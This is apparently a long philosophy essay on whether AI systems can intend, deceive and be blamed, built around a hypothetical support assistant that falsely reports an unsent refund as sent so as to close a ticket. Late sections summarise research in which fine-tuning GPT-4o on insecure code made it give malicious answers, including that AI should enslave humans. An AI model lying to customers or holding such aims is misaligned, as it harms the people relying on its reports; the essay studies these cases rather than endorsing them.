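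Bratman describes an intention by what it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he thinks that intentions control conduct, that we tend to keep them without reconsidering, and that we reason from them about how to carry them out. Someone who intends to visit her mother on Sunday will look up the trains, turn down an invitation for the same day, and not reconsider the visit every morning. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned Bratman's account of these roles into a formal theory, offered partly as a specification for artificial agents.

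One false reply is not enough for the knowing assistant to meet this standard. If it intends to close the ticket, it should look for ways to do so and rule out replies that would keep the ticket open. A system that merely tends to produce closing phrases at the end of a conversation has no such intention.

The second premise is only about states of mind, not about which acts count as intentional. A person can do something intentionally without intending it. A man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisonous. He poisons the household intentionally, but he does not intend their deaths, which are no part of his plan. Bratman thinks our interest in holding people responsible can affect which acts we call intentional without distorting how we classify their states of mind.

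Some philosophers, such as Michael Thompson, deny that intending is a mental state. They think that to intend to do something is to be already on the way to doing it, even if one has barely begun. If they are right, duplicates in different places might have different intentions, because what someone is on the way to doing can depend on where she is. But this view has trouble with mistakes. A woman who takes a wrong turn still intends to walk home by the shortest route, though she is no longer doing so. This is hard to explain unless her intention is a mental state.

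### Defining a state by its role

Functionalists hold that whatever state plays the role of an intention is an intention. This may look circular, because the role of an intention involves beliefs and desires, and their roles involve intentions. David Lewis's solution is to define all the states together. In the case of the knowing assistant, let *r*, *a* and *i* be three internal states, and let T(*r*, *a*, *i*) be the claim that they are related as follows:

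- Reading "unsent" in the log puts the system in *r*.
- *a* makes the system favour replies that close the ticket.
- *r* and *a* together cause *i*.
- *i* causes the reply "sent", and lasts until the ticket closes.

The system then intends to deceive its customer if and only if

∃*r* ∃*a* ∃*i* [T(*r*, *a*, *i*) ∧ the system is in *i*].

The formula doesn't use the words "belief" or "intention", and it doesn't mention what the states are made of. This version is far too simple, since a program of a few lines could satisfy it. A serious version would need many more clauses, for example about what the system would do if the log changed or if it could close the ticket just as quickly by being honest. But if every clause refers only to internal states and to the system's inputs and outputs, duplicates will satisfy the same clauses.

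### Twin Earth, arthritis and Swampman

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has an exact double there. (This ignores the water in human bodies, but a different substance would avoid the problem.) In 1750, neither could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that when Oscar says "water" he is nevertheless talking about H₂O, while his double is talking about XYZ.

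Other philosophers applied the same reasoning to thoughts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, content externalism is the view that the contents of our attitudes, including our intentions, depend constitutively on things in the external world. On this view, Oscar and his double have different beliefs and intentions about what they drink.

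In Tyler Burge's best-known example, a man tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. But if the same man, with the same body and the same sensations, had grown up in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh, he would be right. Burge concludes that the man would then have a different belief, even though the only difference is in how other people speak. According to the encyclopedia entry *Content, Mental*, Burge thinks nearly all the thoughts we can put into words depend on the outside world in some such way.

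Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, shows why this view is attractive. Two people may disagree about what penguins eat and how many kinds there are, but they are both thinking about penguins, partly because of their causal connections to the birds. We can therefore think with a concept that we only partly understand. Sawyer believes this is also true of moral concepts such as fairness and deceit. If so, what someone intends when she resolves never to deceive anyone depends partly on what deceit is, not only on how she would explain it.

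Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman walks and talks as Davidson would. But Davidson believed it would have no thoughts and mean nothing by its words, because it had never encountered any of the things it seemed to be talking about.

Some theories of content support this conclusion. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) discusses teleosemantics, the view that a state's content depends on its function, which in turn depends on a history of natural selection or learning. Lalor compares a man having a heart attack with a duplicate of him that appears at that moment and so has no such history. The man's heart is malfunctioning because it isn't doing what hearts evolved to do. But the pump in the duplicate's chest has no function, so it can't malfunction. If the duplicate's brain states also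 aren't supposed to represent anything, they can't misrepresent anything, and so they have no content.

Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no thoughts. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that their theory is empirical, and that intuitions about such an improbable event are not good evidence against it. Lalor takes a middle position, on which content depends on causal history but a few moments of history may be enough. In his example, Swampman appears just as the man he duplicates is about to brush away a fly, and a moment later both begin to move their hands. If there is a fly near Swampman too, his eyes follow it and he keeps waving, and Lalor thinks the states controlling his hand are then about that fly. But if something moved Swampman every instant to another planet with a different fly-like creature, Lalor thinks he would never have enough contact with any one creature to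 think about it.

### A glass of water for a guest

If content externalism is correct, the second premise is false of intentions as we ordinarily describe them. To see whether this matters morally, we can adapt Putnam's example. Hannah lives on Earth and has an internal twin on Twin Earth, where the taps supply XYZ instead of H₂O. Each has a guest taking a medicine that forms a deadly poison with XYZ but not with H₂O, and nobody on either planet knows this. Each host thinks "I'll get her some water" and fills a glass at the tap. Hannah's guest is unharmed, but her twin's guest dies.

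According to an externalist, Hannah intends to give her guest water, whereas her twin intends to give hers XYZ, which is not water. But neither intends any harm, and neither is to blame. The twin's act was impermissible in relation to the facts because of what was in the glass, not because of what her intention was about. If someone had secretly filled Hannah's tap with XYZ, she would still have intended to give her guest water, and her guest would have died too.

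In another version, both hosts want to kill their guests. Each has read in an old book that "water" is fatal to anyone who takes this medicine. The book is wrong on Earth but right on Twin Earth, so only Hannah's twin succeeds. Their intentions involve different liquids and different victims, but neither difference makes one motive better than the other. Anyone who thinks outcomes don't affect the degree of blame will therefore judge them equally to blame.

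Cases like Burge's are more difficult because the moral character of an intention may depend on the concept involved. Imagine two internally identical clerks who have the same poor understanding of the word "deposit". Each decides to keep a customer's deposit. In the first clerk's community, a deposit is money the firm has to return, while in the second's it is a fee the firm is entitled to keep. An externalist can say that only the first clerk intends to keep money the firm owes to someone else, which sounds worse. But both clerks think a firm may keep or return a deposit as it likes. If the first clerk is to blame, it is probably for not finding out what a deposit is, and the second was just as careless. So blame seems to depend on how the clerks understood what they were doing.

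Swampman is a bigger problem for the second premise. Suppose the first thing he does is pour a guest a glass from a bottle marked "poison". Davidson would say that Swampman intends nothing, so there is no motive to evaluate and the guest's death is not murder. If Davidson had done the same thing, he would have been a murderer. On Lalor's view, the difference between them could disappear within seconds, but it would still exist at first.

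### What duplicates share

The argument about AI systems is valid only if "intentions and attitudes" means the same thing in its first two premises. The examples of the hosts and the clerks suggest that the phrase should cover only what internal duplicates have in common. On that reading, the first premise seems plausible for the evaluation of motives, and for degrees of blame if neither outcomes nor history affect how much blame is due. The second premise is true only if internal duplicates do have attitudes in common.

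The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) defines narrow content as content that does not depend on an individual's environment, and adds that its existence is controversial. Jerry Fodor and Brian Loar accept that Oscar's thoughts about water differ in one way from his double's, but think that the two sets of thoughts also share a narrow content. This view fits the intuition that people who are exactly alike inside have the same mental lives. It also helps explain behaviour, since Hannah and her twin seem to go to the tap for the same reason.

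One proposal, which Fodor defended, is that a narrow content is a function from environments to ordinary contents. If N is the narrow content of Hannah's thought about what she will pour, then

N(Earth) = H₂O and N(Twin Earth) = XYZ.

The word "I" works similarly, because one rule makes it refer to whoever is speaking. The main objection is that N isn't about anything until we add an environment, so it is doubtful that N is a content at all. This matters if we judge motives by what they aim at. A defender could say that Hannah's state yields a kind aim in both places. But the defender would also have to show that no environment could turn a kind aim into a cruel one, and the example of the two clerks makes that less obvious.

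Another proposal is that Hannah and her twin both think of the stuff as a watery substance, roughly a clear, drinkable liquid. Joe Levine suggests that even Swampman might have a concept like this. Lalor replies that people can think about watery substances only if they can specify them by referring to something, such as water itself or a clear liquid, and that such reference depends on causal connections to the actual world. If so, the description would not be narrow either.

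We might be able to judge some motives without settling this dispute. The knowing assistant's reply contradicts its own record. If an engineer copies the conversation into a test system, the duplicate's record isn't about any real refund, but its reply still contradicts that record. This conflict between two internal states may be all we need to call the reply dishonest. It doesn't answer Davidson, though, because states without content cannot contradict each other.

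### When the right role is not enough

The other half of the second premise is that a state's role makes it an intention, whatever it is made of. The best-known argument against this is John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to write answers as good as a native speaker's. But he doesn't understand the questions or his answers. Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough for understanding.

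A common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But the system might understand something that the man doesn't. The example shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about. It doesn't show whether anything else in the example understands Chinese, which is what functionalists and Searle disagree about.

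Searle's point is often put in terms of original intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something. Nye and Yoldas (2021), in *Artificial Moral Patients*, contrast beliefs with tree rings and sentences. A tree's rings can indicate its age, but they aren't mistaken if their number doesn't match it. A written sentence can be mistaken, but only because it expresses someone's thought, whereas a belief can be mistaken in its own right. In Searle's view, a computer's symbols are like the written sentence, and mean something only because people interpret them.

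Searle thought the brain's physical causal powers account for the difference. He called his view biological naturalism, although it does not require living tissue. In an essay on the moral status of AI, Iglesias explains it by analogy with artificial hearts, which pump blood although they contain no organic tissue. Similarly, an inorganic brain might be conscious if it reproduced the physical mechanisms that cause consciousness in animals. Running a program does not reproduce them, because the same program could run on a network of water pipes.

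On this view, exact physical duplicates have the same intentions, but functional duplicates may not. Searle could therefore accept that intentions supervene on internal physical states while denying that they supervene on functional organisation, which is the stronger claim we need for comparing people with computers. It is hard to say which causal powers matter. We can tell whether an artificial heart works because we know that hearts are for pumping blood. If brains are for reasoning and controlling behaviour, a computer with the right organisation might do this too. If they are for producing consciousness, we still need an argument that intentions require consciousness.

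### Whether intentions require consciousness

Many philosophers have argued that AI systems cannot be moral agents because they are not conscious, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one. Some think that deliberation requires consciousness, and others think that understanding why an act is wrong requires feeling moral emotions. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that many mental states involve no feeling. In her examples, Kaitlyn can believe that Switzerland is a country, and Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without there being anything it is like to have that belief or desire. Semler thinks the same is true of intentions, especially if intending is a matter of having a plan.

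Semler accepts that a moral agent's states must be available for use in memory and reasoning. But a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no feelings, would have such states. It would pull its hand away from a hot stove without feeling pain. If Semler is right, it could also intend to deceive someone.

However, the people in her examples are conscious. A defender of the requirement might say that Kaitlyn's belief counts as a belief only because she could bring it consciously to mind. Semler can answer that the leading theories of belief don't require this. Representational theories require only an internal representation of the right kind, and functionalist theories require only the right causes and effects. But philosophers who take consciousness to be the source of all intentionality would not accept those theories.

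On one version of this last view, the second premise is half right. Farkas (2008), in *Phenomenal Intentionality without Compromise*, describes the idea that what some conscious states are about is inseparable from what it is like to be in them. Philosophers who accept this usually think that such intentionality depends only on the subject's internal states. Hannah would share it with her twin but not with a zombie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* adds that if some form of dualism is true, exact duplicates must share their intrinsic non-physical properties as well. In that case, even a perfect physical copy might not be a complete duplicate.

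Consciousness might also matter to moral agency but not to intention. Someone could accept that a zombie intends to deceive people but decline to blame it because it has never felt what being deceived is like. This would not be an objection to the second premise.

### Attitudes as patterns of behaviour

Daniel Dennett thinks we should look for attitudes in patterns of behaviour. We take the intentional stance towards something when we predict what it will do by asking what it believes and wants. He holds that anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict in this way is, by definition, an intentional system. On his view, there does not have to be a separate internal state for each belief.

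Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm and believes that it is cold adds little to a mechanical explanation. Nye and Yoldas distinguish real beliefs and goals by their flexibility. A person's beliefs and goals combine with many others to explain very different kinds of behaviour. A chess program's state of "wanting to capture a bishop" has no effects outside chess, so they think it is about capturing only because of the purposes for which people use the program. They thought it overwhelmingly unlikely that any AI system of 2021 was flexible enough to have real beliefs and goals. The point about chess programs is harder to apply to a language model that can discuss chess, refunds and French grammar in one conversation, though flexible talk may not require equally flexible internal states.

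On Dennett's view, internal duplicates will usually have the same attitudes, because they would respond to the same signals in the same way, though an interpreter who describes one as drinking water and the other as drinking XYZ could still find a difference. Systems that are very different inside might also have the same attitudes. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a long conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic list. If its replies always matched a person's, a strict interpretationist would have to say that it had that person's beliefs. A functionalist could deny this, because the machine has no separate states that work as a record and an aim and combine to produce a reply.

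The table shows what these views imply about the intentions of duplicates.

| View | Must functional duplicates have the same intentions? | Must physical duplicates? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism with narrow content | Yes | Yes |
| Content externalism | No | No |
| Teleosemantics | No | No |
| Searle's biological naturalism | No | Yes |
| Intentions require consciousness | Only if consciousness is itself functional | Yes, if consciousness depends only on a subject's physical states |
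| Interpretationism | Yes, if we describe behaviour without reference to surroundings | Yes, on the same condition |

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible because they lack intrinsic intentionality, also called original intentionality, and cannot regard their actions as their own. He thinks responsibility requires both because a responsible agent commits itself to what it does. Someone who deliberately deceives another can defend or repudiate the deception, but someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has made no commitment to answer for.

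Sampling is the last step in producing each fragment of a model's text. The network gives each possible next fragment *i* a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The system then draws a fragment at random according to these probabilities. T is a setting called the temperature. If the only candidates were "sent", with a score of 2, and "unsent", with a score of 0, the probability of "sent" would be about 88% at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.5. Some systems draw only from the most probable fragments. Others always take the most probable one, so the choice is not random.

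Keshet argues that a random draw of this kind is not a choice, because an action is free only if it is attributable to the agent, and randomness doesn't make it attributable. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the model has no intentions, because the draw happens after the model has scored the possible fragments. If the knowing assistant always took the most probable fragment, there would be no random draw, and it would still say "sent" because of its record and its aim. If it has an intention to deceive, we should expect to find it in the states that produce the scores.

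Keshet gives other reasons for thinking that those states mean nothing to the model. Its training rewards predicting text rather than understanding it. Its symbols are connected only to other symbols, and models that also process images often make little use of the images. When a model reasons step by step, it is only producing more text by the same method. However, Keshet describes training only as predicting the next fragment of text, which leaves out the later rounds that adjust a model according to how well its own replies score. Also, a system trained only to predict might acquire beliefs because they help it predict. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann take this possibility seriously, and think that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

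Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states have meaning for it. But functionalists can agree, since their theory is about internal organisation, and they can use Block's machine to make the same point. Keshet's argument therefore depends on Searle's stronger claim that no functional organisation is enough to give states meaning for the system. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical, so he could still accept that intentions supervene on physical states.

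Keshet's point about commitment depends less on Searle. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and he thinks it cannot reconcile the two. People are inconsistent too, but they can often recognise this and retract something they said. We could test whether a model can do so reliably, and for reasons that stay the same between conversations.

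### Free will without a mystery

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that an AI system could be an intentional agent with free will. He sets three conditions, which he takes to be jointly sufficient for free will:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different things it could do.
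- **Causal control:** its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think it does. This is close to Dennett's method, but List treats success in explaining a system as an agent as *evidence* of agency, not as what agency consists in. Similarly, the fact that gravity explains so much is evidence that it exists.

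He spells out causal control with two conditional claims. In the case of the knowing assistant, the first is that it would not have said "sent" without intending to deceive the customer. The second is that, with the same intention, it would also have said "sent" in other similar circumstances. If both are true, the intention may explain the reply better than a list of billions of activations, because slightly different activations could have led to the same reply.

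List argues that a computer running a deterministic program can still have alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Many exact states of the machine might fit the description "has a record that the refund is unsent and wants to close the ticket". Some of them might lead to a lie and others to a vague apology, so both are possible given that description. The objection that this is only because the description leaves out details would count equally against human alternatives, since explanations of human choices leave out the details of people's brains in the same way.

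List's use of explanation is less convincing when he considers a chess computer. He thinks we should not credit it with free will, because we can explain its moves without mentioning choice. He adds that an AI system too complex to explain this way in practice would be in a similar position to a human being. But calculating every step of a strong chess program is not practical either, and its opponents do better by asking which move would help it win. Nye and Yoldas's test of flexibility seems a better way to exclude the chess computer.

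List does not claim that any current system has free will, but Frank Martela argues that some agents built on language models already have a functional kind. List thinks free will doesn't require consciousness. He also thinks it isn't enough for moral responsibility, which requires a capacity for moral thought too. Great apes, for example, probably have free will in his sense but largely lack that capacity. So even if the knowing assistant met all three conditions for free will, it would not follow that we could blame it.

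### What a chatbot wants

Interpretationists can say what a chatbot wants without first deciding whether its states have original intentionality. Suppose a company's chatbot is polite and quick, and we wonder whether it wants to help customers, please them or close tickets. In most conversations, all three goals would lead to the same replies, so we need cases where they would lead to different ones, such as when the truth would help a customer but also annoy her and keep the ticket open. On Dennett's view, if we can keep predicting the chatbot's behaviour across many such cases by assuming it has one of these goals, then that is what it wants, and there is no deeper fact to discover. List would say only that our success in predicting its behaviour is good evidence that it has that goal.

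The cases also have to include different users and instructions, because language models can give inconsistent answers when the wording changes. If an instruction to act as a ruthless salesman reversed the chatbot's apparent goals, we might attribute the goals to the chatbot in that conversation, but not to the model in general. If its behaviour changed with every rewording, so that no goal helped us predict it, an interpretationist should conclude that it does not want anything.

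## Whether it matters that the states were learned rather than designed

Suppose a company trains an assistant to handle refunds. It turns out like the knowing assistant, ready to deceive customers to close their tickets, though nobody wanted this. At another company, an engineer who understands neural networks far better than anyone does today wants an assistant that deceives customers. She works out which weights would produce one and enters them by hand, and they happen to be identical to the first company's. Given the same message and the same log, the two assistants have the same internal states and send the same false reply.

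If a moral verdict supervenes on internal states, it must be the same for both assistants. In the notation used for Clara's promise, V(s, e) stays the same when only e changes, and the origin of the weights is part of e. This argument is valid, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that origin matters, because they will offer the two assistants as a counterexample to internal supervenience. We therefore need to ask why someone might judge the assistants differently. They might think that a designer supplies whatever meaning a system's states have, that the values training instils don't belong to the system, or that training is a kind of manipulation.

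### Moral status and blame

In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) propose a principle of "ontogeny non-discrimination" (ontogeny is the way something develops). Under this principle, beings that function alike and have the same conscious experiences have the same moral status, even if one developed naturally and the other was designed. Bostrom makes a similar claim in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*.

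The best evidence offered for the view that a being's origin does not directly affect its moral status is that most people already accept this about human beings. In the past, many thought that bloodline or caste affected a person's moral status. Now even opponents of human cloning generally agree that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. Origin can still matter indirectly, by changing what the being is like. A medical procedure that caused a fetus to develop without a brain would affect the child's status, but a child who lacked a brain from natural causes would have the same status.

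However, the principle concerns moral status, not blame. Something has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that we ought to treat it in certain ways for its own sake. A baby has moral status, but we don't blame it for keeping its parents awake. Beth's case shows that origin might matter to blame even if it doesn't matter to status. Many people doubt that she is to blame for killing George, but nobody thinks that the psychologists made it less wrong to hurt her by giving her a killer's values. A historicist about blame can therefore accept Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle.

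They also allow that a being's origin can affect what particular people owe it. Parents have special duties to their own child that they would not have to another child exactly like her. Origin may also affect who is entitled to blame an agent. If a company deliberately made an assistant that deceives people, it would be hypocritical for the company to complain when the assistant deceived the company's managers, but a customer could still fairly complain.

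### Whether a designer supplies the meaning

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers can never be moral agents on their own. On the traditional account she uses, an agent's mental states, including an intention to act, must cause an outward event that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. Computers meet much of this standard, since their internal states cause outward events that can hurt people. But Johnson denies that those internal states are mental, and adds that even if they were, none would be an intention that comes from freedom.

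Johnson thinks that computers have intentionality, because they are poised to respond to inputs in certain ways and are directed at states of the world, but that their designers put it there. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm, and learns the most efficient way to do so. Its designer may not know exactly how it works, but Johnson thinks its intentionality still comes from the designer, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn".

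This seems right about the worm program, whose designer chose the goal and left the program to learn only the means. But nobody at the first refund company chose the aim of closing tickets by deception. The engineers' choices of data and scoring help to explain why the assistant has this aim, much as a school's choice of exams helps to explain why some pupils cheat. That doesn't mean the engineers or the school supplied the aim.

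In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of a toaster, the purpose of making toast exists in the designer's mind, and nothing inside the toaster represents it. We could find out what the toaster is for by asking its designer. But if we asked the first company's engineers what their assistant is for, they would say that it is for informing customers, and we would then predict the wrong reply. Johnson might answer that the landmine also did something its designers didn't want, but they had built it to respond to pressure, and it exploded under the child for the same reason that it would have exploded under a soldier.

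Johnson's point about freedom doesn't depend on design. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, but only John forms the intention to shoot her. Johnson traces this difference to his freedom. She accepts that some learning systems may not be deterministic, but says we have no way of knowing whether they are free as people are. We would have the same doubt about a computer that came together by chance, so the doubt is no reason to distinguish between learned and designed systems.

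### Content from training

On teleosemantic theories such as Ruth Millikan's, states can get their content from functions that nobody designed. Natural selection gave frogs the ability to catch flies, so a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has mistaken the dirt for a fly. Training is also a kind of selection, because it shifts the weights towards whatever would have scored better. Perhaps it gives a network's states functions too.

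*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that seems to count against this. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and replies to both castaways itself. It has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the people who read them. A model that has learned only from text appears to be in the same position.

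Coelho Mollo and Millière think this appearance is misleading. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, they set two conditions for an internal state to be about something. The state must have a causal and informational link to that thing, and the system must have a function that involves the world. A model can meet the first condition, because links through other people's words are sometimes enough. For example, we can think about Aristotle even though our only links to him are of this kind.

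It is harder to show that a model has a function involving the world. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming words, a task about relations between words. Grindrod imagines a complex artificial language whose expressions don't refer to anything. A network could learn to predict texts in that language very well, so predicting well doesn't require a function of representing the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the function may come from fine-tuning, the later, much shorter rounds of training. If people rate a model's replies for truth, fine-tuning selects for replies that fit the facts.

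Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning made the difference between having content and lacking it, since models were already producing impressive text beforehand. But brief training can determine what an ability is for. A police dog's sense of smell comes from evolution, but a few months of training make the dog sit when it smells explosives, and make its sitting count as a warning. A more serious difficulty is that raters can reward only replies that *seem* true to them, so the function that training selects for might be sounding right or pleasing the rater.

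Grindrod thinks we should ask instead whether a model's words have meaning, and that theories of linguistic meaning give a more favourable answer than theories of mental content. Suppose he is right, and the knowing assistant's reply means that the refund has gone out. The reply is then false, but it needn't be a lie. A clerk who reads out a false sentence in a language she doesn't know says something meaningful and false without intending to deceive anyone. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that even if Millikan's theory fits language models, this doesn't show that the models connect words with the world intentionally. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) defends only the limited claim that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which they get from the traces that people's dealings with the world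 leave in language.

The knowing assistant's record of the refund is more likely to have content than most of its other states, because the record depends on a log that changes when the bank makes a payment. But even if the record is about the refund, that doesn't show that the assistant intends to deceive. On Bratman's account, the assistant would also have to keep to the aim of deceiving and look for ways to achieve it. Selection in training may help determine what a state is about, but it doesn't guarantee that the state functions as an intention.

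Teleosemantics does make origin relevant, but it doesn't favour training over design or the reverse. The first company's assistant could get its functions from training, and the second company's from the engineer's plans, as tools do. An assistant whose weights arose by chance would have no functions, like Swampman. The two companies' assistants might have different functions, since the engineer built hers to deceive customers, whereas training may have selected the other's states for closing tickets, with deception as a side effect. But both assistants will say whatever closes the ticket, and neither responds to the customer's interest in the truth. If we judge their motives by what they share, as in the case of the two hosts, this difference in function doesn't make either motive better.

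### Whose values they are

A system's aims might have content without really being its own. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) distinguishes the ethical principles that people impose on an AI system from what he calls "AI's own ethics". A system would have its own ethics if it could work out which moral principles to follow, form intentions based on those principles, and revise them when it found inconsistencies.

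Lu supports this with an analogy from games. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers attributed its win to sheer computing power and to the methods its designers had given it for evaluating positions. AlphaGo learned to play Go with human guidance, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. They discovered strategies that professionals then studied, and it seems natural to say that they came to understand the game. Lu thinks that a system that developed moral principles in a similar way, and that people could learn from, would have an ethics of its own.

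But Lu counts the values that current models acquire in training as imposed, because engineers decide which values to train them for. He says that a system trained by reward and punishment learns only how to earn points. AlphaGo, however, also learned from a reward that its engineers had chosen. Lu could reply that the engineers chose only the goal of winning and AlphaGo found the strategies for itself, whereas training from human ratings instils the goals themselves. This is a real difference, but it means that AlphaGo owns its methods and not its goals. If engineers rewarded a model for fairness and it found brilliant new ways of being fair, it would be just like AlphaGo, but by Lu's standard its values would still be imposed.

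People don't choose all their ends for themselves either. Parents praise children for sharing and scold them for lying long before the children can judge whether these are good rules. Upbringing builds on feelings a child already has, such as sympathy, but fine-tuning also builds on dispositions a model already has from pretraining. Another possible difference is that good parents explain their rules and hope their children will eventually think for themselves. Some parents don't, though, and we still hold their children responsible when they grow up.

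The most important difference may be whether the learner can later revise its values. A woman who grew up among snobs may come to see at thirty that snobbery is unfair, and gradually get rid of it. A model may criticise its own values in a conversation, but the conversation doesn't normally change its weights, so the next one starts with the same values. This seems a good reason to say that the woman owns her values more fully, but it concerns what each of them can do now, not where their values came from. If an engineer designed a system that could revise its values as the woman did, that system would own its values more fully than a trained system that couldn't.

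Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, excuses machines on the related ground that, although they may choose their actions, their designers have predetermined the beliefs and desires on which they base their choices. This describes the engineer's assistant well, but it describes the trained assistant only if "predetermined" just means that outside causes gave it its desires, which is also true of a child's first desires.

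### When training changes a model's values

If Beth is excused because psychologists changed her values, perhaps a model is excused in the same way because engineers trained it. The comparison is better for fine-tuning, which can change a model that already has settled ways of responding. It doesn't work for pretraining, because an untrained network has no character to lose and so is more like a young child, or like Mele's Athena, than like Beth.

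In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise "misaligned", including some that said AI systems should enslave human beings. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

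Models that the researchers fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same flawed code when the user in each example requested it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone did not cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the original examples was harming someone who trusted it.

Later experiments produced similar results with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about sports, and as many as 40% of the answers were misaligned. Researchers at OpenAI found that they could largely reverse the change with a few hundred good examples.

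The table compares these cases with Mele's four conditions for excusing a manipulated agent.

| Condition | Beth | Pretraining | Fine-tuning on flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier values had long ruled out such acts | Yes | No, it had none | Roughly, since the original model gave no misaligned answers |
| She was responsible for those earlier values | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Manipulation changed her values suddenly and radically | Yes | No, it had none to change | The change was sudden and radical, but not the researchers' aim |
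| She can't act otherwise, except from implanted values | Yes | Does not apply | Apparently not, since most answers were not misaligned |

Fine-tuning fails to meet Mele's conditions mainly because the model was never responsible for its earlier values. A historicist could drop this requirement, as Mele seems to do when he denies credit to Mike, the little rascal who woke up kind. But the historicist would then need another way to tell which values were the model's own. GPT-4o's helpful manner came from earlier fine-tuning. Before that, the model could continue a text in the voice of a saint or a swindler. If the researchers' fine-tuning excuses the model's malice, it is hard to see why OpenAI's fine-tuning shouldn't cancel any credit for its helpfulness. Someone could consistently hold that a model deserves neither blame nor credit for any value it gets from training, but this view no longer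 depends on the contrast between manipulation and normal development that made Beth's case persuasive.

The researchers also probably didn't manipulate the model in Mele's sense, because they were training it to write flawed code and didn't expect the malice. The model is more like Arpaly's partygoer, who became devoted to work because of a change in his hormones. If we hold people responsible after accidental changes like his, fine-tuning doesn't excuse a model merely because the change was sudden and the model didn't choose it. The model may have another excuse, such as lacking the abilities that moral responsibility requires, but any system with the same weights would have that excuse too, whatever its origin.

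### Designers who foresee the result

The engineer who typed in the weights knew exactly what she was making, but nobody foresaw what fine-tuning on flawed code would do. To find out whether this difference matters, we need a case in which someone plans an agent's whole character from the beginning, without changing any values the agent already had. Todd (2019) quotes one from Mele in *The Replication Argument for Incompatibilism*. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows enough about the universe to work out what any zygote would grow into. She creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, and it becomes Ernie, a man with ideal self-control. Thirty years later, Ernie deliberates rationally, decides that a certain act is best, and brings about the event by doing it.

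Incompatibilists, who think nobody could be responsible if determinism were true, use this case to argue for their view. They claim that Ernie is not responsible, and that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from other people in a deterministic universe. Mele's four conditions don't excuse Ernie, because he never had other values to lose. A designed AI system's position is therefore closer to his than to Beth's.

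Todd makes the same point with a longer story. A traveller on a distant planet finds a transparent dome with a society inside. She watches a man called Barry keep a new employee waiting while he plays golf, lie about his car breaking down, and arrange for the employee to take the blame for a fraud. She is furious with him. Then she finds thousands more domes where exactly the same things are happening. She learns from an inscription that an architect called Jane made 10,000 deterministic universes that all follow the same script. Todd thinks the traveller would stop resenting Barry, and would be right to. Barry is still an awful person, but if anyone is at fault for his lies, it is Jane or the scriptwriter.

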